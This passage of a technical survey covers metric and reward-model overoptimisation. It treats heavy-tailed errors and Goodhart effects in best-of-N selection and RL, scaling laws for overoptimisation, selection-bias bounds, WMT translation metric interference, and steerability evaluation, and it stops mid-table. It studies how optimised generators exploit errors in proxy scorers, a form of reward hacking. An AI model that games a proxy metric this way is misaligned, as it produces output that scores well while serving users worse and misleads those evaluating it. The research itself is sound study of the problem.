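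*Whether or Where?* (2026) simulated best-of-N selection with up to 512 candidates and varied the distribution of the metric's errors. Normal errors never produced a downturn in quality. The heaviest-tailed errors, drawn from t-distributions with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, produced one at all six levels of correlation between metric and quality. A higher correlation only delayed and softened it. When the size of the errors varied from text to text, selection could do worse than picking at random, and one metric that failed had a rank accuracy of 0.83. A good average correlation on a validation set therefore doesn't show that a metric is safe to optimise.

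### Rare errors and the penalty on K

Penalising K keeps a trained generator close to its starting model, but does not always prevent it from over-optimising the proxy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a generator can reach an arbitrarily high average score with K close to zero and no improvement in quality.

Suppose the metric overrates one output in a million by 1,000 points, and training raises the frequency of that output to one in a hundred. The average score goes up by about 10 points. But quality hardly changes, and K is only about 0.08, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16, because 99% of the outputs are the same as before.

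Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite when errors are independent of quality and light-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are exponentially rare or rarer. If quality has no upper limit, it rises without limit as the penalty weakens. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds best-of-N less exposed than penalised training. For a class of distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones, the winning score grows no faster than a power of ln N. This bound on the score does not guarantee quality, and the class excludes power laws.

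Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with both models, and used the better one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores for those texts were roughly normally distributed. A search for token sequences with extreme scores also found no scores high enough to produce the catastrophic case. The models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

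If errors are usually light-tailed, the falls in quality that other researchers have measured need another explanation. Kwa and colleagues attribute them to errors that depend on quality, like the false claim about strokes. Quality can fall even when errors average zero at every quality level. If only middling drafts have large errors, for example, very strict selection will pick middling drafts.

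*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a formula for a simple case of such dependence, in which answers are either correct or wrong. The scores of each group follow a normal distribution, with means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw. Best-of-N first helps and then hurts if correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers have the wider spread. The turning point is roughly

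N* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) )

Suppose faithful summaries of the trial average 80 points with a standard deviation of 5, and unfaithful ones average 70 with a standard deviation of 9. The formula gives exp(100/32), or about 23 drafts. At that point the best unfaithful summary's score catches up with the best faithful one's, though quality may not peak at exactly the same point. A wide spread among unfaithful summaries is plausible because a scorer may penalise some false claims heavily and reward others.

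### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of this rise and fall. Human labels were too expensive, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold standard" reward model as true quality. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the comparisons. Finally, they optimised the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy.

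Writing d for √K, they found that the gain in gold score over the original model followed these curves:

- best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − bd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

The constant a sets how quickly quality improves at first, and b sets how quickly the improvement shrinks. Both vary by method and proxy. For best-of-N, quality peaks where the slope, a − 2bd, equals zero, which is at d = a/2b, or K = a²/4b². The gain there is a²/4b. It falls back to zero at d = a/b, where K is four times its value at the peak.

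With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when K = 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples. It returns to zero at K = 25, which takes roughly 200 billion. Best-of-N can therefore pass the peak in practice, but it would need far too many samples to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since K keeps growing as training continues. Its curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues note that the formula for this curve probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

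The best-of-N formula, chosen using data for up to 1,000 samples, still fitted when tested on up to 60,000. This makes it more convincing than a formula checked only against the data used to choose it.

One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. With 30, the top answer was about stirring liquid, and with 100, it was a tornado. The proxy's scores for these answers rose from 0.23 to 0.65 to 0.90, while the gold model's scores fell from 0.48 to −0.15 to −0.34. With 30,000 samples, the top answer was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. Results for single questions are noisy, and the curves show averages over many questions. But the pothole's score also shows that the gold model made errors, which the experiment counts as true quality.

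Larger proxies and more training data both gave higher peaks in quality. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger generator started at a higher quality and gained less, but its quality peaked at almost the same K. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger K than best-of-N for the same improvement, so K is a poor way to compare the two methods. The methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead of K.

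Of the four variants, Gao and colleagues linked the regressional one to a, because selecting for noise makes quality rise more slowly than the proxy score. They attributed b mostly to the extremal one. Answer length could involve the extremal variant, if longer answers are better only up to a point, or the causal variant, if longer answers merely tend to come from better-informed writers. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects, because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warned that the curves might not hold for more capable models.

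The specific curves are now mainly of historical interest because both the generators and the scorers were small by current standards. Wahi also warns against assuming that quality always rises and then falls. Later theoretical work on selection found that, depending on the conditions, quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall at once, or fall before it improves.

### Overoptimisation in direct preference training

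Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that a generator can still exploit a proxy under direct preference optimisation, even though the method has no separate reward model. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three versions of the method and seven strengths of the penalty on KL divergence. GPT-4 then judged how often each model's summary beat the one in the dataset.

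As the penalty weakened and K grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties, the models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model began to get worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO, a variant of the method that aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected outputs. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so the results don't favour either formula.

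Length was part of the problem, and smaller models relied on it more. But adding a correction for length to the training objective did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. The usual training statistics did not reveal the problem either. For two of the three versions, a model's accuracy in telling preferred outputs from rejected ones had almost no relation to its win rate. In the third, the relation disappeared when Rafailov and colleagues compared only models of the same size.

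They attribute this to a training objective that leaves too much undecided. Suppose raters compare summaries A and B of the trial twice and prefer each once. Nobody has rated a third summary, C. The loss depends only on how the probabilities of A and B have changed relative to each other. Starting from equal probabilities, the model can minimise the loss by giving A and B 50% each, but it does just as well by giving them 0.1% each and C the remaining 99.8%, even though C may be terrible or excellent. In a toy experiment with short sequences of actions, all three versions of the method moved substantial probability to sequences outside the training data.

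These results come from older models, and GPT-4 judged the quality rather than people. If GPT-4 shares some of the biases in the training preferences, actual quality could start to decline earlier than the curves show.

### Quality gains and the amount of preference data

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons made a proxy more robust, but they had no neat formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If the proxy has learned from M comparisons, the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

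√(min(ln M, K))

More optimisation pressure therefore helps when K is smaller than ln M. When ln M is smaller, the developer is short of data, and applying more pressure risks overoptimisation because there is no more information to use.

As in the best-of-16 example, the reasoning uses the fact that the expected maximum of n independent normal values is at most σ√(2 ln n), where σ is their standard deviation. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and in the simplified model they give no information about any others, so the generator can do no better than pick the best of those 2M. A separate argument limits the gain to σ√(2K), whatever the data. Aouad and colleagues prove that suitable comparisons and a suitable proxy can come within a constant factor of the combined limit, and that the result has the same form when the preference labels are noisy.

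They also tested the formula on language models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training data came from 1,000 prompts with 300 pairs of responses each, and M ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each trained proxy, they ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score. They also tried reweighting the samples by exp(β × score), which approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a penalty on K.

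A formula that explained all the variation in the peaks would have an R² of 1. The formula √(ln M) had an R² of 0.970 to 0.992 with clean labels and 0.947 to 0.963 with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the clean ones. The table compares four formulas for the smallest proxy, using best-of-N and clean labels.

| Formula for the peak | R² |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 |
| ln M | 0.990 |
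| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish much less well between ln M and √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, the two fitted about equally well, and with noisy labels ln M fitted very slightly better. In the tests with clean labels, √(ln M) fitted better for the larger proxies.

Either way, additional data soon bring small returns. When M grows 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, √(ln M) grows by only 40%. The relevance of the data also matters, so the full theory replaces M with pM, where p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Without that adjustment, the formula would not match the experiment, because N = 8,192 corresponds to a K of about 8. ln M passes that value at around 3,000 comparisons, yet the peaks kept rising as M increased far beyond that.

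The researchers examined the gold scores for four prompts and found them skewed rather than normal, so the fit doesn't depend on the theory's assumptions holding exactly. But no human judged the responses, and the researchers didn't train a generator against the proxies. Like the 2022 work, the experiment measures how one model departs from another. If readers and the gold model disagree about what makes a good summary, the formula doesn't capture the resulting loss.

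### Are plans safer?

Choosing a plan by its average score looks safer than choosing every output by its score, because the errors should largely cancel over many documents and the developer makes only one choice. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) provides a way to quantify this argument. The paper is about researchers who search their data before deciding what to report. Someone who tests 2,000 genes for a link with weight loss and reports the strongest will usually find that link weaker when repeating the study.

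They prove that selection inflates the expected result by at most

s√(2I)

Here s is the scale of the error in each score, and I is the mutual information between the choice and the scores, which measures how much the choice depends on them. The errors must have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. For a choice among eight options, I is at most ln 8, or about 2.08 nats (3 bits). If each score is an average over n independent documents, the scale of its error shrinks to s/√n.

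Suppose the developer tries eight plans on 500 trial reports and keeps the plan with the best average score. If the errors are independent, the bound is s√(2 × 2.08/500), or about 0.09s. Suppose she instead writes eight summaries of each report without a plan and keeps the highest-scoring one. If the eight are equally good and the errors are normal, the winner's score is inflated by about 1.42s, the expected maximum of eight normal errors. Averaging over more reports doesn't reduce this inflation, because she selects a favourable error in every report. For equally good plans, the same calculation gives an inflation of 1.42s/√500, or about 0.06s.

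If she settles on a plan before seeing any scores, I is zero and selection adds no inflation. If she lets a program choose among eight revisions of the plan in each of 100 rounds, using the same 500 reports every time, I can reach 100 × ln 8, which raises the bound to 0.91s and removes most of the protection.

Choosing among plans gives this protection but also leaves less real quality to gain. In the earlier example, where quality and error had equal variance, picking the best of eight drafts raised true quality by about 1.0 standard deviation. The average quality of summaries written from different plans probably varies less than the quality of individual drafts. If its standard deviation is 0.2, even a perfect choice among eight plans gains only about 0.28.

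A more serious objection concerns errors that all the documents share. Russo and Zou's bound limits the difference between a plan's score on these 500 reports and its expected score on new ones, but not the difference between its expected score and its true quality. Suppose the scorer gives longer summaries higher scores, and one of the eight plans produces summaries twice as long as the others. That plan's score is then too high on every report, and averaging over 500 or 5,000 reports doesn't remove the error. Checking the plan on new reports wouldn't reveal it either, because their scores would be too high as well.

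Even a small shared component makes a large difference. Let r be the correlation between the errors on two reports summarised with the same plan. The error in the plan's average score then has the scale

s√(r + (1 − r)/n)

With r = 0 and 500 reports, this is 0.045s. With r = 0.1, it is 0.32s. Choosing the best of eight equally good plans then inflates the score by about 0.45s instead of 0.06s. That is still less than the 1.42s from choosing individual outputs, but adding more reports will no longer reduce the inflation much, and a program that searches thousands of plans could find one whose score is inflated far more by the shared error.

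A plan can also exploit such an error more thoroughly than selection can. Drafts from one prompt may all run from 180 to 220 words, so choosing among them can't add much length, but a plan with twelve headings can double the length. Similarly, the rewritten prompt in Wahi's document-review system brought the judge's favoured terms into the reviewer's explanations.

A plan written without the metric avoids selecting for the metric's errors, but it can still produce text on which the metric is unreliable. The four Cochrane headings might produce summaries whose layout and frankness about limitations were rare in the scorer's training data. K would then be large even though no score had influenced the text. The scorer could overrate or underrate such summaries. Overrating may have raised the SummaC scores of the two-step plans of Du and colleagues, while a scorer that had learned to associate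 admissions of uncertainty with poor writing would underrate the Cochrane plan. A developer who keeps overrated plans and drops underrated ones because of their scores is again selecting for the metric's errors.

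## What happened in machine translation

Gao and colleagues used a model in place of human judges, but people judge the entries in the yearly competition run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The judges are bilingual annotators, many of them professional translators. Researchers have used their ratings to train strong metrics, and translation teams have for years used those metrics to steer their systems' outputs. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) count 36 teams in the 2025 round, eleven of which reported using MBR decoding. The annotators' ratings then provide an independent check on whether a higher metric score meant a better translation.

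### Direct and indirect interference

Pombal and colleagues call interference direct when the metric is used to choose among a model's outputs, as in best-of-N or MBR decoding, and indirect when it is used in training, either to filter the data or as a training signal. They expected direct interference to distort scores more and tested one case of each.

In the direct case, the translation model Tower-v2-7B generated 20 candidates for each text, and MBR decoding selected one of them. The baseline was greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. COMET and BLEURT are learned metrics that compare a translation with a human reference, while chrF counts the short character sequences that the two texts share. The table gives the English–Chinese scores, where higher is better.

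| Decoding | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 | 39.14 |
| MBR with chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 43.45 | 43.97 |

COMET, BLEURT and chrF scores were each highest for the translations chosen with that metric. A lead of more than one COMET point would normally mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system over 90% of the time, but that rule of thumb assumes that COMET was not used to choose the translations. Choosing translations with a learned metric lowered the two overlap scores by three to five points.

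Metrics often disagree, so a rise in one and a fall in another is not necessarily suspicious. To see how much disagreement is normal, Pombal and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter model with its 70-billion-parameter version, using greedy decoding, which uses no metric, for both. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of the texts. When the improvement came from COMET MBR instead, the two metrics still agreed on about 63% of the texts. COMET rose while chrF fell for about a third, leaving only about 4% for the reverse. Even where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost two points on average.

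MBR with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores relative to chrF, though by less. Scores from the two learned metrics correlate at 0.75 on individual translations, probably because the metrics have similar training data and architectures. A developer would have the same problem if they steered summaries of the blood-pressure trial with one learned scorer and checked them with another trained on similar ratings.

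None of this proves that COMET is the metric at fault, because chrF gives low scores to good paraphrases and so may underrate translations picked by a learned metric. Pombal and colleagues therefore checked COMET against human scores from WMT's 2024 round. They compared GPT-4, which annotators had rated best for English–Chinese, and Tower-v2-70B with COMET MBR, each with the same four systems, none of which had used COMET. COMET overstated Tower's advantage relative to the human scores, as it had relative to chrF.

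Using language-model judges as the metric was no safer. When Prometheus 2, a small judge model, supplied the MBR scores for Chinese–English, its own average rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. The same pattern appeared with a second judge, InstructScore. Translations selected using either judge also scored slightly higher with the other.

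Data filtering had a milder effect. Pombal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or for the highest scores on a reference-free metric. Filtering with CometKiwi raised the CometKiwi score from 67.8 to 73.0, COMET from 76.8 to 79.3 and chrF from 24.4 to 26.6, and every other metric improved as well. Interference alone does not easily explain gains on every metric. It is harder to tell which filter is best, because the models trained on MetricX's selection had the best MetricX scores and those trained on XCOMET's selection had the best XCOMET scores.

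### Correcting an inflated score

Pombal and colleagues also propose a correction, MINTADJUST, which estimates what the interfering metric would have said if nobody had steered by it. It needs no human ratings. To correct COMET, it works as follows:

1. Collect translations from a system that no metric has steered, such as Tower-v2 with greedy decoding.
2. Score them with COMET and with four other metrics: chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX.
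3. Train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees, to predict each COMET score from the other four.
4. Score the steered system's translations with the four other metrics, and replace its COMET scores with the forest's predictions.

The 2024 round was a good test because Tower-v2 with COMET MBR had come first in all eleven language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in all of them with human annotators. Pombal and colleagues used soft pairwise accuracy to measure how well each metric ranked Tower against its rivals. For each pair of systems, this takes the p-values for one system being better than the other, one based on the annotators' judgements and one on the metric, and subtracts their difference from 1. If the p-values are 0.05 and 0.35, the pair scores 0.70. The right-hand column covers only the strongest rivals, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini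 1.5 Pro.

| Metric | All rivals | Strongest rivals |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

Pombal and colleagues present MINTADJUST as the most accurate method, but its lead over uncorrected COMET is 0.0001 across all rivals and 0.007 among the strongest, with only about 32 comparisons in the latter group. A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems' translations reached 0.866. It was the best of 18 versions compared on the same data, so selection probably inflated its score somewhat too.

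In the uncorrected row, XCOMET and MetricX ranked the systems no better than COMET did. This matters because researchers who steer by one metric usually evaluate with another. MINTADJUST takes its inputs from metrics that share some of the distortion, and its users have to know which metric the developers steered by.

### Human ratings of translations chosen by metrics

A year earlier, *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) used human raters to compare ways of choosing a translation. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 128 translations of each text, and either MBR or a reference-free estimator selected one. Raters marked errors in the translations of 400 texts for each of six language pairs, with the same rater judging every system's translation of a given text. Scores ranged from 0 to 25 error points.

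No single metric brought a general improvement over greedy decoding. In four cases the raters found the chosen translations significantly worse, including Chinese–English with MetricX and English–Malayalam with its reference-free version, MetricX-QE.

Most other learned metrics failed to detect the problem. Raters judged translations chosen with MetricX-QE worse than greedy ones, yet the chosen translations scored higher on six other learned metrics when averaged over all language pairs. Their XCOMET-XXL score, for example, was 84.4, compared with 82.3 for greedy translations. Scores fell on two older learned metrics, COMET22 and BLEURT, and on all the overlap metrics, but nobody could have known beforehand which learned metrics to trust.

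The kinds of error help to explain the result. This table gives the average error points for Chinese–English user reviews, where lower is better. The ensemble in the last row selects translations using several metrics at once.

| Decoding | Fluency | Accuracy | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.51 | 1.23 | 0.54 | 2.28 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.22 | 2.36 | 0.35 | 2.93 |
| Ensemble | 0.34 | 1.35 | 0.36 | 2.06 |

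Steering by MetricX more than halved the fluency errors but almost doubled the accuracy errors. In one text, a customer asks whether an order has gone out, and the seller answers that it hasn't but can ship in the afternoon. MBR with MetricX or XCOMET-XXL picked a fluent English sentence saying that the seller didn't have the item in stock. Kovacs and colleagues suggest as one reason that MetricX doesn't use the source text.

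CometKiwi and COMET22 both scored the out-of-stock sentence well below the greedy translation, which is why an ensemble of metrics can help. The most successful ensemble ranked the 128 candidates separately by each metric and kept the candidate with the best average rank. It combined learned metrics with overlap metrics such as chrF. Its translations were significantly better than greedy ones overall and the best of all the systems tested in five of the six language pairs. A bad translation has to rank well on many metrics to be chosen, but this can still happen when the metrics miss the same errors.

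Gemini 1.0 Pro is an old model, and only one person rated each translation, so the individual figures matter less now than the pattern.

### The automatic and human rankings of 2025

WMT's 2025 round tested the same thing with dozens of competing systems. In August, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) ranked the systems by automatic scores and warned that the ranking might favour those that used re-ranking or MBR. For most languages, its method, AutoRank, averages scores from MetricX, XCOMET, CometKiwi and two language-model judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. It then rescales the averages so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets the number of systems. For the official ranking, published in November, annotators marked errors in the output of about 18 systems per language pair and, in most pairs, rated each passage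 from 0 to 100.

AutoRank ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model, first in 15 of the 16 language pairs that human annotators later judged. The annotators placed it in the top group, level with the best system, in only two pairs, English–Italian and English–Korean. They placed Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group in 14.

The next table shows some of the larger differences between the automatic and human rankings. The automatic place counts only systems that people also rated. A range such as 8–12 means the annotators' ratings don't determine the exact place. The human ranking usually includes a human translation as an entry.

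| System | From English into | Automatic place | Human place | Metric at output time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | None reported |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | Estonian | 1 | 5–6 | None reported |
| In2x | Japanese | 2 | 9–16 | MBR |
| Laniqo | Italian | 10 | 17–18 | MBR and quality estimation |
| Algharb | Ukrainian | 6 | 1–3 | MBR and quality estimation |
| Algharb | Chinese | 4 | 1 | MBR and quality estimation |
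| Claude 4 | Chinese | 12 | 2–5 | None |

Re-ranking can't be the whole explanation. Algharb used it and rose, while Shy-hunyuan-MT, whose developers didn't report using it, fell in almost every language pair. *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, by Zheng, Li and colleagues, describes a model trained first on other models' translations and then with reinforcement learning. According to Kocmi and colleagues, the rewards were XCOMET-XXL and a language-model judge that used the organisers' judging prompt with a different model. They suggest that this may account for the gap. If so, it is what Pombal and colleagues call indirect interference, and its effect was large.

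Some of the changes in rank are smaller than they look, because the leading systems' automatic scores were close. The human ratings are also noisy. On a set of English–Chinese passages that all the annotators rated, the annotators' scores correlated at only 0.23. Algharb averaged 88.4 on those passages and Shy-hunyuan-MT averaged 88.2.

The separate scores for English–Czech make the interference easier to see.

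| System | XCOMET | GPT-4.1 as judge | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.574 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.639 | 89.4 | 87.1 |
| Claude 4 | 0.522 | 83.0 | 79.6 |
| Laniqo | 0.608 | 69.9 | 66.1 |

XCOMET ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first and Laniqo second out of 42 systems. The GPT-4.1 judge ranked Laniqo 30th, and human raters ranked it near the bottom of the 20 entries they saw. This looks like the re-ranking bias the organisers had warned about, and averaging XCOMET with the judges reduced it but did not remove it. The GPT-4.1 ranking was much closer to the human one for this language pair, although the findings list only one annotator for it.

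The largest falls had a different cause. The task included Egyptian Arabic, but systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. Annotators gave Shy-hunyuan-MT and Algharb, first and third on AutoRank, 3.2 points out of 100 each. They gave GPT-4.1, tenth on AutoRank, 77.0. Quality estimators usually receive no information about the target language or dialect, so a fluent text in the wrong one can score well whether or not anyone has steered by the metric.

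### The 2026 round

For the following year, the organisers announced that they would publish no preliminary automatic ranking and that people would evaluate every system except obviously broken ones (WMT, 2026). In earlier rounds, they had used automatic scores to choose which systems people would evaluate, so a good system that scored too low could be dropped before anyone read its translations. To make the larger evaluation affordable, they planned to sample weaker systems less and less as ratings came in.

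Metrics still order systems well on average. *Hy-MT3* (2026) quotes results from WMT's 2026 comparison of metrics, in which the best evaluator reached a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.924 over eight main language pairs. chrF reached 0.890, much higher than its 0.596 in the 2024 comparisons with Tower. The two chrF figures come from different systems and languages, and the 2024 figure covers only comparisons that include a system steered by COMET. A high average can also come from easy comparisons between good and bad systems, so it is weak evidence of whether a metric overrates the systems that used it.

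### Real gains behind inflated scores

A system can improve even if its metric score is inflated. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that Tower, the system whose COMET scores Pombal and colleagues set out to correct, still won eight language pairs in the human evaluation. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked much lower in human evaluation than on automatic metrics, but it was still the best of the small open systems in ten language pairs and was rated above the human translation in seven. It is unknown how much of that came from the metric rewards and how much from imitating stronger models.

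Another method that trains on a metric, Direct Quality Optimization, appears in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*. It is a variant of direct preference optimisation that uses a quality estimator in place of human preferences. Applying it to some of a multilingual model's languages produced improvements in all of them. Here too, human evaluation confirmed the improvements.

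The 2025 results contain a rough before-and-after comparison. The organisers ran Command A with a plain prompt, and one team entered a version with preference tuning, MBR decoding and a reasoning step. The table leaves out Korean, which used a different scale, and Maasai, where almost every translation was unusable. Lower AutoRank scores and higher human ratings are better.

| Language pair | AutoRank, plain | AutoRank, steered | Human, plain | Human, steered |
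|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

AutoRank improved in all six language pairs. Human ratings rose in four, though the two versions were too close to separate in Italian. The ratings fell slightly for German. They fell sharply for Egyptian Arabic, perhaps because the changes moved the model toward standard Arabic. The team changed several things at once, so the results don't show how much MBR contributed. But a reader relying on AutoRank alone would have expected the largest gain in Italian and a solid one in Egyptian Arabic.

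MBR with BLEURT clearly reduced errors for Freitag and colleagues in 2021, but MBR with a single metric brought no useful improvement for Kovacs and colleagues three years later. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that the results differed because the generators had changed. Older systems often wrote clumsy sentences, which metrics are good at filtering out. Gemini's greedy translations were already fluent, and raters found fewer errors in them than in the human references, so there was less to gain and the metrics' biases mattered more. The human ratings that Tan and colleagues collected fit this account, since selection helped their smallest model far more than their largest.

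## Consistency and faithfulness under each kind of steering

The translation results compare one metric with another, or with no steering, so they don't show how steering through a plan would have performed. None of the studies described so far compares a plan with a metric on the same task, with the same generator and the same human raters. The closest is the dialogue experiment by Chawla and colleagues, which compared original plans with metric-edited ones. A wider comparison has to draw on studies that each test one or two kinds of steering.

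It also has to distinguish between reaching the target and leaving everything else unchanged. Suppose a developer asks for an easier version of the blood-pressure summary. A method that makes it easier every time is consistent. But a version that is also chattier is unfaithful to the request, and one that drops the dizziness figures is unfaithful to the trial.

### Measuring unrequested changes

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* measures success in reaching the target separately from side effects. It scores each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty (the Flesch-Kincaid formula), formality (based on the parts of speech used), variety of vocabulary, and length. A program computes all four scores, so a judge's mistakes can't distort the results.

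Let z₀ be the position of the source text, z* the position the user asks for, and ẑ the position of the output. The steering error is the distance ‖z* − ẑ‖. To split it, let u be the direction from z₀ to z*, as a vector of length 1, and let a = (z* − ẑ) · u be the part of the error that lies along that direction. Then

- miscalibration = |a| / ‖z* − z₀‖
- orthogonality = ‖(z* − ẑ) − a·u‖ / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

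Miscalibration is the overshoot or undershoot as a share of the change requested. Orthogonality is the movement perpendicular to the requested change, as a share of the total distance the text moved.

Suppose the first draft of the trial summary scores 0.8 for difficulty and 0.7 for formality. The developer wants to lower difficulty to 0.4 and keep formality the same, but the model returns a text that scores 0.5 for difficulty and 0.4 for formality. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or 0.32. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, because the model made three-quarters of the requested change in difficulty. The text moved 0.3 on each scale, a total distance of 0.42, so orthogonality is 0.3/0.42 = 0.71.

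Side effects of that size were typical. The researchers took 64 source texts, set 32 goals for each, and used instructions such as "make this slightly more formal". The model with the fewest side effects, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median orthogonality of 0.72. Larger models came closer to the target, but their side effects were hardly smaller. When asked for harder text with no mention of formality, Llama 3.3 70B also made the text more formal. Its steering error was 0.40 on requests to move difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.54 on requests to move them in opposite directions.

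### Prompting, selection and training on one measure

The same study tried three remedies on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The first was better prompts. Median miscalibration fell from 0.67 to 0.44 when the prompt included directions for making each change and left out the instruction to change nothing else. One prompt asked the model to explain its proposed edits, the closest the study came to using a plan. Detailed prompts like this one tended to reduce miscalibration, but side effects stayed severe under every prompt. Some prompts that kept the instruction to change nothing else reduced side effects slightly.

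Best-of-N did better but required more computation. With four attempts, the 8-billion-parameter model reached a median steering error of 0.404, slightly below GPT-4.1's 0.429 with a single attempt. Each further doubling of N, up to 128, lowered the error by at most 0.031. The model could evidently produce good rewrites, but it rarely did.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers kept only difficulty and formality, asked for one change at a time, and used the steering error as a penalty. The table gives averages over 1,024 requests.

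| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one attempt | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Untrained, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on the full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

A single attempt by the trained model came much closer to the target than the best of 128 attempts by the untrained model. The trained model had slightly more side effects, but the untrained model kept its side effects low partly by returning the source text unchanged for 13% of requests. In the last two rows, the reward covered only one of the two goals. Rewarding only closeness to the target more than doubled the side effects, and rewarding only the avoidance of side effects produced a model that missed the target by more than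 the untrained one did.

The researchers also asked the trained model to change both qualities at once. Before training, orthogonality was 0.22 when the two changes went together and 0.33 when they went against each other. After training, it was 0.32 in both cases. The researchers interpret the smaller gap as a sign of more independent control, but the gap closed mainly because results got worse on the easier requests, where the two changes went together.

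Selection, training and evaluation all used the same formulas here. This is less of a problem than in translation, because the formulas defined the request. But the Flesch-Kincaid formula predicts readers' ratings poorly, so a text that hits its target may not be easier to read. None of the four scales measures meaning. The trained model rewrote far more of each text. The researchers removed rewrites unrelated to the source but did not check whether the rest kept the facts.

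### Simplifying to a set reading level

*Findings of the TSAR 2025 Shared Task on Readability-Controlled Text Simplification* (Alva-Manchego, Stodden and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that scored both reading level and preservation of meaning. Twenty teams simplified English teaching texts from level B2 or C1 of the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR) to A2 or B1. The CEFR runs from A1 for beginners to C2 for the most proficient.

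A classifier estimated the level of each output. The level error is the root-mean-square distance from the target level, so a system that is one level off on half its texts and right on the others scores 0.71. MeaningBERT, a learned metric, measured how similar in meaning each output was to the source and to a simplification by an English teacher. The table shows some of the 48 entries.

| Team | Method | Level error | Similarity to source | Similarity to reference |
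|---|---|---|---|---|
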